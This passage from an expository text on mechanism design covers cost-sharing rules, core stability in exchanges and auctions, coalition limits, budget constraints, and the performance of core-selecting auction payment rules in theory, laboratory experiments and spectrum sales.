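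A three-team example based on theirs shows that the loss can be this large. The telescope can operate on half the nights, and the teams have equal shares. On half the nights, all three teams want the data, and their values are slightly less than 1, 1/2 and 1/3, in random order. On each of the other nights, the data is worth 1 to one random team and nothing to the others. The teams report their true values. Moulin's procedure rejects every night that all three teams want, because the teams drop out one after another. It accepts all the other nights, and the one team that wants the data pays 1 credit. Each team therefore gets a value of 1 on a sixth of the nights, or 1/6 per night on average.

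If the telescope operated on the shared nights instead, each team would get an average of almost 11/18 on half the nights, or almost 11/36 per night, which is H₃ (about 1.83) times as much. But no team has a reason to change its reports. If a team raised its lowest report to 1/3, the telescope would operate on that shared night, but the team would pay 1/3 of a credit for something worth slightly less, while its other nights give it a full unit of value per credit.

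Onyeze and colleagues prove that this weakness is not peculiar to Moulin's procedure. Their lower bound applies to every mechanism built in this way from a one-shot rule that meets the following conditions:

- Truthful reporting is best for each participant, whatever the others report.
- Participants with equal reports get the same access and pay the same amount.
- Anyone who reports a value of at least the full cost gets access.
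- Nobody pays more than their report, and those without access pay nothing.
- Payments cover the cost whenever anyone gets access.
- The rule meets some technical conditions, for example that higher reports never reduce anyone's access and that payments have an upper limit.

For any such rule, there are shares and values for which some equilibrium is no closer to the core than γ = Hₙ/16 − 1. If payments must also equal the cost exactly, the bound rises to Hₙ − 1, which matches what Moulin's procedure achieves. Hₙ does not reach 16 until there are about five million participants, so the first bound rules out nothing for smaller groups. Both bounds concern the worst equilibrium for the worst values, and another equilibrium may be closer to the core.

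The proportional rule avoids the loss but is not truthful. It gives everyone access if the reports total at least 1, and each participant pays in proportion to their report. Onyeze and colleagues show that this rule has an equilibrium in the core, apart from the same vanishing error. But their result requires that each team can choose only the constant by which it divides its values, for example because software submits the reports. A team that could report anything might claim a low value on nights when it expected the others to pay.

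## Counting only the coalitions that could realistically form

An outcome is in the core only if no coalition of any size can improve on it. In a market with 40 airlines and eight airports, there are about 200 trillion coalitions whose members could trade with one another, and most have more than 20 members, all of whom would have to agree on a plan. Some designers therefore test an outcome only against the coalitions they think could form. An exchange may then have a stable outcome without a subsidy, even if its core is empty.

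### Limiting the size of a coalition

Bichler and Waldherr define an outcome as n-coalition stable if no coalition of n or fewer participants could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. They consider a coalition of a dozen participants too costly to form in most markets.

Lindsay (2017), in *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges*, discusses an example by Lester Telser where this limit matters. A small airline can fly up to two passengers at a cost of 85, and a large airline can fly up to three at a cost of 150. Travellers 1, 2 and 3 would pay 55, 60 and 70 for a seat. The small airline carrying travellers 2 and 3 yields the largest gain, 60 + 70 − 85 = 45.

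Travellers 2 and 3 must each pay at least 55, or the small airline would do better to take traveller 1 instead. They therefore gain at most 5 and 15, or 20 between them. But the large airline could carry all three travellers for a gain of 185 − 150 = 35, which is enough to make all four better off, so the core is empty. If only groups of up to three can form, the deal with the large airline is impossible, and a fare of 55 each is stable.

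Limiting the size of coalitions does not help if small ones can block every outcome. In both the 90/120 game and the exchange where three traders hold one good each, some pair can always do better by leaving, so no outcome is even 2-coalition stable.

### Buyers with limited budgets

Core outcomes are much harder to compute when buyers have budget limits, which gives designers another reason to ignore large coalitions. In an example from Bichler and Waldherr, two sellers offer the same good. Buyer 1 values it at 10 but has only 1 to spend, and buyer 2 values it at 9. Seller 1 has a reserve price of 0 and seller 2 a reserve price of 4. The efficient trades are between buyer 1 and seller 1, which creates 10, and between buyer 2 and seller 2, which creates 5. But seller 1 then receives at most 1 and buyer 2 pays at least 4, so they would both gain by trading with each other at a price of 2.

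In the stable outcome, buyer 2 buys from seller 1 at a price between 1 and 4. Buyer 1 cannot afford seller 2's reserve price, so there is no second trade, and the total gain is 9 instead of 15. Without the budget limit, both buyers could pay the same price, anywhere from 4 to 9, and the efficient trades would be stable.

When budgets are unlimited, every core outcome maximises total value, so an operator can find the best allocation first and look for prices afterwards. With budget limits, the best allocation may have no stable prices, so the operator has to search for both together. Bichler and Waldherr prove that finding the most valuable core outcome, or showing that there is none, is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but checking a proposed core outcome is hard because it requires showing that no coalition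 has a better trade. If only pairs can block, the problem is in NP, because a single integer program can include a condition for every pair.

An operator could avoid this difficulty by not asking about budgets, but buyers would then have to lower their bids to what they can afford. Suppose buyer 1 values item A at 4 and item B at 10, with a budget of 4. Buyer 2 values A at 2 and B at 3, with a budget of 3. Each wants one item. If buyer 1 bids 4 for either item, the highest total bid gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a total value of 7. Swapping the items would raise the total value to 12, and buyer 1 could bring about the swap by offering B's seller slightly more than 3.

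Budget limits can also empty the core. Suppose two sellers have one item each and no reserve price. Buyer 1 values the two items together at 10, has no use for just one, and has a budget of 3. Buyer 2 values either item at 4 and has a budget of 2. If buyer 1 gets both items, at least one seller receives no more than 1.50 and would rather sell to buyer 2, who can pay 2. If buyer 2 gets an item, the sellers receive at most 2 between them and would rather share buyer 1's budget of 3.

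If only pairs can block, this market has a stable outcome, but it creates a value of 4 instead of 10. Buyer 2 gets an item for nothing, because at any higher price the other seller would offer a better deal. Buyer 1 and the two sellers could all do better together, but they can't block the outcome because they are a group of three.

For exchanges with no core, the study's 2018 preprint, *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers*, proposes prices based on the least core, which minimises the largest gain from leaving. The published version measures this gain by what every member of a coalition could obtain, and an operator can allow for the gain by relaxing one constraint in the optimisation problem. In the example, buyer 1 could get both items for 1.50 each. Buyer 2 can offer a seller at most 2, so that seller would gain at most 0.50 by leaving.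 No outcome reduces that gain further, and this one creates the full 10.

### Airport slots and fishing rights

Bichler and Waldherr tested their methods on two kinds of simulated market. In the first, eight airports sell 40 or 80 take-off and landing slots. Each airline wants one pair of slots, each at a different airport, and its budget is between 50% and 100% of the highest value it places on any pair. In the second, fishers trade rights to catch two kinds of fish. These simulations draw on data from an exchange in New South Wales with more than 600 fishers. Fishers who wanted to leave the industry would sell either all of their shares or none, so the exchange needed package bids.

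The algorithm uses constraint generation to look for prices that make the most valuable allocation stable. If there are none, it tries the next most valuable allocation. The table shows how many of eight simulated markets of each size the algorithm solved within ten minutes, either by finding a stable outcome or by proving that none exists. The average time for the solved markets is in brackets.

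| Market | Coalitions of up to five | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 airlines, 40 slots | 8 (0.8 s) | 8 (3 s) |
| 25 airlines, 40 slots | 8 (5 s) | 8 (98 s) |
| 25 airlines, 80 slots | 8 (49 s) | 2 (294 s) |
| 50 airlines, 40 slots | 8 (12 s) | 5 (426 s) |
| 50 airlines, 80 slots | 8 (84 s) | 0 |
| 5 fishing buyers, 5 sellers | 8 (2 s) | 8 (2 s) |
| 5 fishing buyers, 10 sellers | 7 (57 s) | 6 (25 s) |
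| 10 fishing buyers, 10 sellers | 3 (278 s) | 1 (322 s) |
| 10 fishing buyers, 15 sellers | 0 | 0 |

With 40 airlines, the limit of five reduces the number of coalitions from about 200 trillion to 343,280. Bichler and Waldherr also tried starting with small coalitions and gradually adding larger ones. When markets with 40 or 50 airlines and 40 slots remained unsolved after ten minutes, this method had reached stability against coalitions of about 23 members on average. With 80 slots, the figure was about eight.

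Bichler and Waldherr conclude that stability against coalitions of four or five members can be computed even for large markets. The airport results support this better than the fishery results, where the algorithm failed with only 25 participants. Even when only coalitions of up to five members were considered, three of the seven solved markets with five buyers and ten sellers had no stable outcome.

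The simulations also covered markets in which buyers could not report their budgets. When buyers lowered their bids to what they could afford, the gains from trade fell by about 9% in the airport markets and 32% in the fishery markets. (The paper gives both 8.09% and 9.31% for the airports, but only the second matches its results by market size.) When buyers instead bid their full values, some had to pay more than their budgets in 16 of 24 airport markets and 17 of 32 fishery markets.

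These losses come from hidden budgets, so they don't measure the effect of ignoring large coalitions. They are also calculated on the assumption that buyers who can report their values and budgets do so truthfully. In the fishery markets, the losses are measured relative to outcomes that are stable only against coalitions of up to three members. Core outcomes have to satisfy more constraints and might create less value, so the loss relative to the core could be smaller than 32%.

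### Who can communicate

Size is only a rough guide to whether a coalition can form, since three strangers may find it harder to organise than thirty members of a trade association. In 1977, Roger Myerson proposed representing communication as a network, where a coalition can form only if its members can all reach one another through links inside the coalition. *Coalitional stability in structured environments*, by Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Jennings, studies the core when only these coalitions can block.

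Suppose players 1 and 3 in the 90/120 game can communicate only through player 2. They can no longer leave as a pair, so only the two pairs that include player 2 must receive at least 90. The division (30, 60, 30) is now in the core, and the game no longer needs a subsidy of 15. But the restriction favors player 2, who receives at least 60 in every core division because players 1 and 3 can each receive at most 30.

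A core always exists when the network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops, provided that separate groups never lose by merging. Gabrielle Demange gave an efficient way to find a core division in 2004. Choose any player as the head of a hierarchy, so that every other player has one direct superior. A player's branch consists of that player and everybody below them. Then pay each player

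(the value of the player's branch) − (the total value of the branches headed by the player's direct subordinates).

To see why this is stable, take any coalition S that can form, and let r be its highest member. After most terms cancel, the payments to S add up to the value of r's branch minus the values of the branches that hang below S. Since r's branch consists of S and those hanging branches, its value is at least the sum of their separate values. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total.

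If the network has a loop, some game on it has no core, according to *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*. The subsidy then depends on how far the network is from being a tree. Meir, Zick and colleagues, in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, measure this by the treewidth k. To find it, cover the network with overlapping clusters of players and arrange the clusters in a tree. Every link must lie inside some cluster, and the clusters that contain any given player must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster minus one, for the cover that makes this as small as possible. It is 1 for a tree. For superadditive games, Meir and colleagues prove that

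smallest stable total ≤ (k + 1)·v(N).

The proof begins with games in which each coalition earns either 1 or nothing. A procedure works through the clusters from the outer ends of the tree towards a chosen centre. If the players remaining in a cluster and the clusters beyond it include a winning coalition that can form, the procedure pays 1 to each remaining player in that cluster, then removes all the players in that part of the tree. Every winning coalition that can form ends up with at least one paid member, so the payments are stable. Each round costs at most k + 1 and removes a winning coalition. These coalitions share no players, so they could all have formed at once and earned 1 each. The total paid is therefore at most k + 1 times what the players can earn.

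With 100 players and a treewidth of 2, the smallest stable total is therefore at most three times v(N), compared with about ten times when all players can communicate with each other. The number of links each player has is a much poorer guide to this total, since Meir and colleagues show that it can be an arbitrarily large multiple of v(N) even if nobody has more than six links.

*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* replaces k + 1 with a lower number, the thicket number. Each collection of coalitions that can form, in which every two share a member, has a minimum number of players needed to include at least one from every coalition. The thicket number is the largest of these minimums across all such collections. For three players who can all communicate, the thicket number is 2 and the treewidth bound is 3. Both are worst-case limits, but the 90/120 game needs only 9/8 of v(N).

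The subsidy can be hard to compute even when the network keeps it small. *Characteristic function games with restricted agent interactions* (2016) studies this problem for lines, cycles, trees and networks that are nearly trees. Zou and colleagues note that some of these cases are tractable and others are hard.

### Who can pay whom

Participants who can communicate may still be unable to pay one another, for example because competition law forbids payments between sellers. Grosz and Vanoli (2026), in *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, divide participants into blocks. Money can move freely within a block but can pass between blocks only through market prices. A coalition can upset an outcome only if, in each block it draws members from, it can raise those members' combined payoff. If everyone is in one block, this gives the ordinary core.

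The effect of such restrictions depends on how the market sets prices, as a case adapted from Grosz and Vanoli shows. A buyer values two units of a good at 19 and has no use for just one. Two sellers have one unit each, at costs of 1 and 10. If the market must pay both sellers the same price, there is no trade, because the second seller needs at least 10 and the buyer will pay at most 9.50 per unit. If the sellers can pay each other, the price can be 9 per unit, and the first seller can pass 1 to the second. The buyer then gains 1, the first seller gains 7 and the second breaks even. Paying the sellers different prices, 8 and 10, would give the same result without a side payment.

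Grosz and Vanoli prove that when each buyer and seller can agree their own prices, restrictions on side payments do not change the core. When participants have to share prices, the restrictions can matter a great deal. Some exchanges have an empty core in the ordinary sense but gain a stable outcome if only one side can make side payments, or if nobody can, because a group that wants to leave may also need side payments to do so. These stable outcomes may not create the most value, though. In their example, a ban on payments between sellers prevents a trade worth 8, and larger numbers would make the loss arbitrarily large.

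### Balancing the budget without testing coalitions

A designer can also stop testing coalitions and require only that payments balance and that nobody pays more than they bid. According to Lindsay, David Parkes and co-authors tested several rules of this kind for exchanges in 2001 and found that a threshold rule worked best. It charges each winner

payment = the smaller of (the winner's bid) and (the winner's VCG payment + x),

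where x is the same for everybody and makes the payments add up to zero. Amounts that a seller asks for or receives count as negative. In the earlier sale between one owner and one buyer, where VCG left a deficit of 2, setting x = 1 means that the buyer pays 4 and the owner receives 4.

In Telser's exchange, VCG charges 55 each to travellers 2 and 3 and pays the small airline 95, which leaves a surplus of 15. The same formula balances the budget with x = −5, so the travellers pay 50 each and the airline receives 100.

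Lindsay's own rule gives each winner their Shapley value, calculated as if the losers had already joined. The losers neither pay nor receive anything, but their offers affect how the winners share the gain. In Telser's exchange, traveller 2 pays 47.50, traveller 3 pays 52.50 and the small airline receives 100. The rule always gives one answer for a given set of winning bids. Lindsay considers it fair because, for any two winners, each adds the same amount to the other's gain. But bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting their values, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of winners. With 20 winners, the rule requires solving about a million allocation problems, compared with 21 for VCG. A random sample of the orders in which the winners could join gives an approximation.

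Neither rule is stable here, even against small groups. Traveller 1 offered 55 for a seat that traveller 2 gets for 50 or 47.50, and the small airline could make a better deal with travellers 1 and 3. The fare of 55 is stable against groups of three and also balances the budget.

### Could the excluded coalitions form anyway?

A large coalition may need only a few of its members to coordinate. In Telser's exchange, one possible deal involves four participants, but only two would have to coordinate. Lindsay describes a set of bids under the Shapley-based rule that no single participant would gain by changing. The small airline asks for 120, the large airline asks for 300, travellers 2 and 3 bid 60 each, and traveller 1 bids only 1. If traveller 1 and the large airline agree to change their bids to 50 and 160, the three travellers' bids exceed the large airline's price by 10. The two highest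 bids only equal the small airline's price, so the exchange chooses the large airline. Traveller 1 and the large airline both gain, without needing the agreement of travellers 2 and 3.

Bichler and Waldherr reply that participants face much the same computational problem as the operator. Even for a single coalition, determining whether a profitable deal exists is NP-hard. An operator who knows that certain large coalitions are likely can also add them to the test.

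This reply is more convincing for hundreds of scattered fishers, who had already struggled to bargain in pairs, than for a few large airlines that know one another well. A coalition also needs only a plan that improves on what its members have, not the best possible one. The operator can reduce the risk by testing larger and larger coalitions for as long as time allows. In the airport markets where this reached 23 members, any group with a reason to leave would have had at least 24.

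## How core-selecting rules perform when bidders are strategic

The distance between a core-selecting rule's outcome and the core defined by bidders' true values depends on how far their bids are from those values. Most theoretical work on this question uses the local-local-global auction.

### Why local bidders hold back

Goeree and Lien derive an equilibrium under the VCG-nearest rule when bidders know only their own values. In their model, the two local bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the global bidder's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and all three are independent. The local bidders have a reason to misreport, but the global bidder does not, because if it wins, it pays the sum of the local bids.

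Suppose local 1, whose value is v₁, raises its bid b₁ by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

- It may turn a loss into a win, with a chance of ε/2. Local 1 would then only just win and would have to pay its whole bid, so it would gain v₁ − b₁.
- If local 1 was going to win anyway, its payment may rise by ε/2. This happens when the global bid is between b₁ and b₁ + b₂, and the chance of that is half of local 2's average bid.

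At the best bid, the expected gain and the expected cost are equal, which gives

v₁ − b₁ = (local 2's average bid) / 2.

In equilibrium, each local bidder bids 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, less than its value, or zero if its value is below that amount. This is a form of free riding, since the local bidders can usually beat the global bidder only together, and each would like the other to pay more of the price. Goeree and Lien show that local bidders also free-ride when their values follow other distributions, and that the rule performs even worse under some of them.

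### Where each rule misses the true core

In this equilibrium, the VCG-nearest rule produces 98% of the value and 91% of the revenue that VCG does. Its outcomes are also 26% further from the true core than VCG's, on average. Goeree and Lien measure this distance by squaring the amount each coalition could gain by leaving, adding up the squares, averaging over all possible values and taking the square root.

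For example, suppose the local bidders have values of 0.60 and 0.50 and the global bidder has a value of 0.90. The local bidders should win, and they do under VCG. They pay 0.40 and 0.30, which together is 0.20 less than the global bidder would have paid. Under VCG-nearest they bid only about 0.43 and 0.33, so the global bidder wins and pays 0.76. The seller and the local bidders then have a combined payoff of only 0.76, but they could create a value of 1.10 by trading among themselves, a gain of 0.34.

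If the local values are 0.90 and 0.80 instead, the local bidders win under both rules. VCG charges them 0.10 in total, although the global bidder would have paid 0.90. VCG-nearest charges them 0.90 in total, and the outcome is in the true core.

In this model, VCG misses the true core when the local bidders win, because they pay less in total than the global bidder's true value. VCG-nearest makes them pay that full value, but it misses the core when the global bidder wins, because the global bidder then has to match only the local bidders' reduced bids. Under VCG, it would have to match their true values. Because the reduced bids also let the global bidder win about 66% of the time instead of 50%, VCG-nearest misses the core more often than VCG.

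But under VCG-nearest, no coalition can gain more than 0.34 by leaving, which is the most that the two local bidders take off their bids. Under VCG, the gain can be as large as 1, when all three bidders have a value of 1 and the winners pay nothing. A government that mainly fears an embarrassing result might therefore choose VCG-nearest, even if its outcomes are further from the true core on average.

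### When local bidders have similar values

Independent values are a strong assumption. Two regional phone companies that plan to use the same technology will probably value their licences similarly. In *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Baranov (2010) therefore let the local bidders have the same value with probability γ and independent values otherwise. A local bidder doesn't know which is the case when it bids.

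The table gives the expected revenue under each rule and, in brackets, the chance that the efficient side wins. The rules include the proxy auction, in which software agents raise the bids in small steps. In this setting it charges the same payments as zero-nearest, so the table lists it under that name. The proportional rule has the same equilibrium as VCG-nearest here.

| Rule | Independent values (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | Identical values (γ = 1) |
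|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.583 (100%) | 0.542 (100%) | 0.500 (100%) |
| Zero-nearest | 0.536 (87%) | 0.585 (93%) | 0.667 (100%) |
| VCG-nearest | 0.533 (84%) | 0.520 (84%) | 0.519 (83%) |
| Bid-nearest | 0.500 (81%) | 0.452 (77%) | 0.417 (75%) |
| Pay-as-bid | 0.547 (88%) | 0.541 (90%) | 0.541 (90%) |

The 84% for VCG-nearest with independent values and Goeree and Lien's 98% describe the same equilibrium. The side with the lower total value wins about 16% of the time, but only when the two sides' values are close, so little value is lost.

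Zero-nearest improves the most because of how it treats the smaller local bid. A winner who bid less than half the price pays its whole bid, so a local bidder with a low value expects to pay everything it bids. If values are independent, it may have a stronger partner who will cover the price, so in equilibrium local bidders with values below about 0.37 bid nothing. Those with high values bid almost truthfully. If both local bidders know that their values are identical, neither can hope for a stronger partner. When they make the same bid and win, each pays half of the global bid, so neither could save anything by bidding slightly less. Truthful bidding is then an equilibrium, and the outcome is always in the true core.

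Under VCG-nearest, a local bidder still bids its value minus half of what it expects the other to bid. With identical values this gives b = v − b/2, so each bids two thirds of its value. Compared with independent values, weak bidders bid more and strong bidders bid less, and the two effects roughly cancel. VCG's revenue falls because its payments are lowest when both local bidders are strong, which happens more often when their values are positively correlated.

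Correlated values strengthen the case for core-selecting rules, but much less for VCG-nearest, the rule auctioneers use most. Even with identical values, VCG-nearest raises only 4% more revenue than VCG, compared with 33% more for zero-nearest.

The result for zero-nearest also depends on which equilibrium the bidders reach. When the local bidders have identical values, another equilibrium has one of them bidding truthfully and the other bidding zero. Revenue is then about 0.42, less than under VCG, and the efficient side wins only 75% of the time.

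Ausubel and Baranov also vary the strength and number of the bidders:

- If high values are more common among local bidders, so that the chance of a value below v is v² instead of v, both zero-nearest and VCG-nearest raise more than VCG at every level of correlation. If low values are more common, VCG's advantage grows.
- With three items and three local bidders, coordination becomes harder. Ausubel and Baranov could solve this case for the proportional rule, and found that the local bidders reduce their bids more and that revenue and efficiency fall relative to VCG.
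- If several local bidders compete for the same item, they bid more aggressively, and none of them bids zero.

Goeree and Lien accept that VCG-nearest may do better than VCG when values are correlated. They disagree with Ausubel and Baranov mainly about which assumptions fit real auctions. Ausubel and Baranov think substantial correlation is likely in spectrum sales, but they assume correlation only between the local bidders' values and keep the global bidder's value independent.

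### Bidding too much

In the equilibria above, no bidder bids more than its true value. But each bidder in those models can bid only on the package it wants, and bidders who can also bid on other packages may have a reason to overbid.

In the earlier auction, the local bidders bid 4 and 12, the global bidder bids 10, and VCG-nearest charges the local bidders 2 and 8. Local 1 can lower its payment by also bidding 14 for the pair, although it has no use for b. This bid loses because the two separate bids total 16. But without local 2, the auctioneer would have accepted the 14, so local 2 must now pay at least 14 − 4 = 10. That covers the global bidder's whole offer, so local 1 gets its item for nothing. The trick is risky because if local 2 had bid only 9, local 1 would have won the pair and paid 10 for something worth 4 to it.

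In 2013, Marion Ott and Marissa Beck proved that when bidders know each other's values, every minimum-revenue core-selecting auction has an equilibrium that consists only of overbids, according to Fritsch, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules*.

In 2018, Vitor Bosshard, Ye Wang and Sven Seuken found a more surprising problem with VCG-nearest. A bidder can sometimes pay less by raising its bid on the very package that it wins. An example with four items shows how this can happen:

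- Bidders 1 and 2 bid 7 each for a and b, bidders 3 and 4 bid 10 each for c and d, and all four win.
- Four losing bidders offer 10 each for the pairs ac, ad, bc and bd.
- Two more losing bidders offer 8 for ab and 3 for a alone.

The minimum core revenue is 20, which requires each of the four pairs with an offer of 10 to cost exactly 10. Bidders 1 and 2 must therefore pay the same amount t, and bidders 3 and 4 must each pay 10 − t. The VCG payments are 3, 1, 3 and 3, and the core payments closest to them have t = 4.50.

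If bidder 1 raises its bid from 7 to 8, bidder 2's VCG payment falls from 1 to 0. Without bidder 2, the offer of 8 for ab would beat a bid of 7 for a, but not a bid of 8. The other VCG payments stay the same. Because bidders 1 and 2 have to pay the same amount, both their payments fall to 4.25. Bidders 3 and 4 each pay 0.25 more.

Fritsch and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under VCG-nearest if each bidder wants a single package and no possible set of winners has more than three members. They also prove that when each bidder wants one package, overbidding is never better than truthful bidding under any core-selecting rule in which raising a bid never lowers the bidder's own payment. There are two cases:

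1. If the truthful bid would win, a higher bid wins the same package, and the payment cannot fall.
2. If the truthful bid would lose, consider the lowest bid that would win. At that bid, the bidder adds nothing to the total value, so its VCG payment equals its whole bid. A core payment cannot be lower, so the bidder pays more than the package is worth to it. Bidding even higher cannot reduce the payment.

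The proportional rule and the proxy rule meet this condition when every bidder wants one package. Bosshard, Wang and Seuken argued that they also meet it more generally, but Fritsch and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a rule charges every winner the same percentage of its bid, the lowest that puts the payments in the core. Bidder 1 offers 12 for a or 18 for both items, and bidder 2 offers 9 for b. Bidder 2 must pay at least 18 − 12 = 6, which is two thirds of its bid. Bidder 1 therefore pays two thirds of its bid for a, or 8. If bidder 1 raises its bid for a to 15, bidder 2 must pay only 3, or one third of its bid, and bidder 1's payment falls to 5.

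The 2022 theorem therefore rules out overbidding in the small models that theorists usually study, but not in a spectrum auction where each company bids on many packages. The examples depend on the bidder knowing rivals' bids in detail, so they do not show that overbidding would be profitable for a real bidder who has to guess them.

### A search over 366 rules

Working out an equilibrium by hand is difficult even for one rule, so Bünz and colleagues used a computer to find approximate equilibria for the 366 minimum-revenue rules in their family, which combine different reference points, weights and exponents. They tested each rule in 29 versions of the local-local-global auction, with different value distributions and kinds of correlation. In each equilibrium they found, no bidder could gain more than 0.1% of its maximum value by changing its bid.

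Bünz and colleagues compared each rule with VCG-nearest on three measures: the share of the possible value that the auction achieves, the revenue, and how far equilibrium bids are from truthful bids. They then tested a few rules in a larger auction with eight items, four local bidders and two global bidders, each of whom wants either of two packages. Finding the equilibrium for one rule in this auction took the computer an average of five days.

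The table shows the percentage improvement over VCG-nearest. The three-bidder columns are averages over the 29 versions, and the six-bidder columns come from a version in which local bidders usually have high values.

| Rule | Efficiency, 3 bidders | Incentives, 3 bidders | Revenue, 3 bidders | Efficiency, 6 bidders | Incentives, 6 bidders | Revenue, 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference, weights from VCG payoffs, exponent 0.5 | 0.9 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 32.4 | 4.4 |
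| Zero-nearest | 0.9 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 36.4 | 4.0 |
| VCG reference, weights of 1/bid, exponent 1 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 17.5 | 3.3 |
| VCG reference, reserve-price weights (as in Canada) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Pay-as-bid | – | – | – | −2.7 | −78.7 | −12.7 |

The first rule had the best average over the three measures in the small auctions. Bünz and colleagues also recommend zero-nearest because it is simple and had the best average in the larger auction. Seven other rules, all with reference payments based on the Shapley value, beat VCG-nearest on every measure in all 29 small versions. The researchers could not test these seven in the larger auction because Shapley values take too long to compute.

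The successful rules all give bidders with high values a stronger reason to bid truthfully. With weights of 1/bid, for example, a winner with a high bid pays close to its VCG payment and so has little to gain from bidding less. High-value bidders matter most for efficiency because the main error in the small auctions is that local bidders lose when they should win, which is usually when their values are high. The worst rules give high-value bidders the strongest reason to reduce their bids.

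This pattern may not hold in exchanges. In 2009, Benjamin Lubin and David Parkes found that rules favouring bidders with small values did well in exchanges with a balanced budget. Favouring bidders with large values may also seem unfair, and Bünz and colleagues did not include fairness in their ranking.

The ranking depends heavily on how the three measures are combined. In a simple average of percentage improvements, incentives have most of the influence because they often improve by 10% or 20%, while efficiency rarely improves by more than 1%. An auctioneer who cared only about efficiency would see much less difference between the rules. With independent, uniform values and three bidders, the best of the 366 rules raises efficiency by just 0.29% over VCG-nearest. The largest efficiency improvement in any of the small versions is 3.99%, which would still be a lot of money in an auction worth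 billions.

The three-bidder results may not hold in larger auctions. With independent, uniform values, VCG-nearest raises 9% less revenue than VCG when there are three bidders but 8% more when there are six, and its efficiency rises from 98% to 99.7%. So a slightly larger model reverses Goeree and Lien's revenue ranking of the two rules. Similarly, pay-as-bid raises more revenue than VCG-nearest in Ausubel and Baranov's table but 12.7% less in the six-bidder version with high local values.

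Even an auction with six bidders and eight items is very small compared with a national spectrum sale. The bidders in these simulations also bid only on packages they want, which rules out local 1's strategy of bidding for the pair. All the equilibria require bidders to know how their rivals' values are distributed and to be able to calculate the best response, which may be unrealistic in an auction held only once.

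### Laboratory bidders

Experimenters in a laboratory assign the bidders' values, so they can check whether an outcome is in the true core. Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott (2018), in *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions*, used such an experiment to compare core-selecting auctions with VCG. Both were efficient about equally often, but the core-selecting auctions reached the true core more often and raised more revenue, even when values were independent, which theory does not predict.

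Much of the difference arises because participants reduced or exaggerated their bids in the directions theory predicts, but by less. A core-selecting rule therefore keeps much of the advantage it would have if everybody bid truthfully. This supports Day and Milgrom's argument that a designer should not treat exact truthfulness as essential.

VCG may also perform worse in practice than in theory. Bünz and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Daniel Marszalec compared VCG with three core-selecting rules. All three were more efficient than VCG, even though participants did not follow the equilibrium strategies. Participants may have lowered VCG's efficiency by trying to collude. The equilibrium models don't show this problem because they assume that everyone bids truthfully under VCG, which makes it 100% efficient.

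When there are many packages, deciding which ones to bid on can matter more than the payment rule. In *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?*, Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2013) used laboratory experiments to compare the combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used for spectrum, with the older simultaneous multi-round auction. In the clock auctions, participants usually bid at or slightly below their values, as theory predicts, but they bid on only a few of the packages they could have wanted. They chose these by rules of thumb, such as looking for items that were worth more together. Strong bidders tended to avoid small packages, while weak bidders concentrated on them. As a result, some items went unsold and efficiency fell.

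Participants in other package auction experiments also rarely bid actively on more than a handful of packages, and some auctions that were efficient with simulated bidders were usually inefficient with human ones. If nobody bids on the packages that make up the efficient allocation, no payment rule can recover the lost value. Even if every bid is truthful, the core calculated from the bids may be a poor approximation of the true core, because a losing group might have been willing to pay more for packages it didn't bid on.

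These experiments therefore support core-selecting rules over VCG in small auctions, but give less support to complicated auctions that use them. Laboratory participants also have little money at stake and little time to prepare. Telecom companies have more of both, and may be better at choosing packages and finding profitable ways to misreport.

### Evidence from spectrum auctions

Many spectrum sales have used core-selecting rules, which shows that the rules are practical. The sales don't show whether the outcomes were near the true core, because nobody outside the companies knows what the licences are worth to them, and almost all regulators keep the bids secret.

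Canada is an exception. Its regulator published the bids from its 2014 auction of 700 MHz licences, which raised C$5.27 billion, and its 2015 auction of 2500 MHz licences, which raised C$755 million. Both auctions used a core-selecting rule, so their outcomes are in the core with respect to the published bids. Researchers can calculate what the companies would have paid under VCG or another rule if they had made the same bids. But researchers cannot tell how much the companies had reduced or exaggerated their bids, or how they would have bid under a different rule.

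The bids from the assignment phase of the FCC's incentive auction are more informative about the carriers' true values, because that phase used VCG, which gave carriers less reason to misstate them. The finding that one assignment in six was outside the core of the bids is therefore some evidence about the true core as well. However, it applies to VCG, and the stakes were small compared with the main auction. Testing a core-selecting rule this way would require an estimate of the bidders' values that does not depend on their bids in that auction.

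## What relaxing the core does to incentives

When the core is empty, payments have to come from a relaxed core, and Day and Milgrom's limit on what a bidder can gain from a false bid no longer applies unchanged. Karaca and colleagues derive a different limit for payments chosen from the least core. It depends on the largest epsilon that any allowed bids could produce, and a bidder can sometimes profit by increasing epsilon.

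### A rule for sharing electricity reserves

The rule is for the electricity areas described earlier, which must agree how much of the capacity on the lines between them to set aside for exchanging reserves. Before the day-ahead energy market opens, each area's operator submits a bid stating how much the area would gain or lose for each share of capacity that could be set aside on its own lines. The default share is usually zero, though it is 15% on the Skagerrak link between Norway and western Denmark. The organiser picks the plan with the highest total reported value, and the areas then pay one another. Breakaway groups are a practical concern because European rules let as few as two operators apply to exchange reserves.

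VCG would make truthful bidding best, but its payments would not sum to zero. A small example adapted from Karaca and colleagues shows that changing the formula does not help. Two areas share a line that they can use or leave alone. If they use it, area 1 gains 1 or 0 and area 2 loses 1 or 0. The best total value is 1 if area 1 gains 1 and area 2 loses 0, and 0 in the other three cases.

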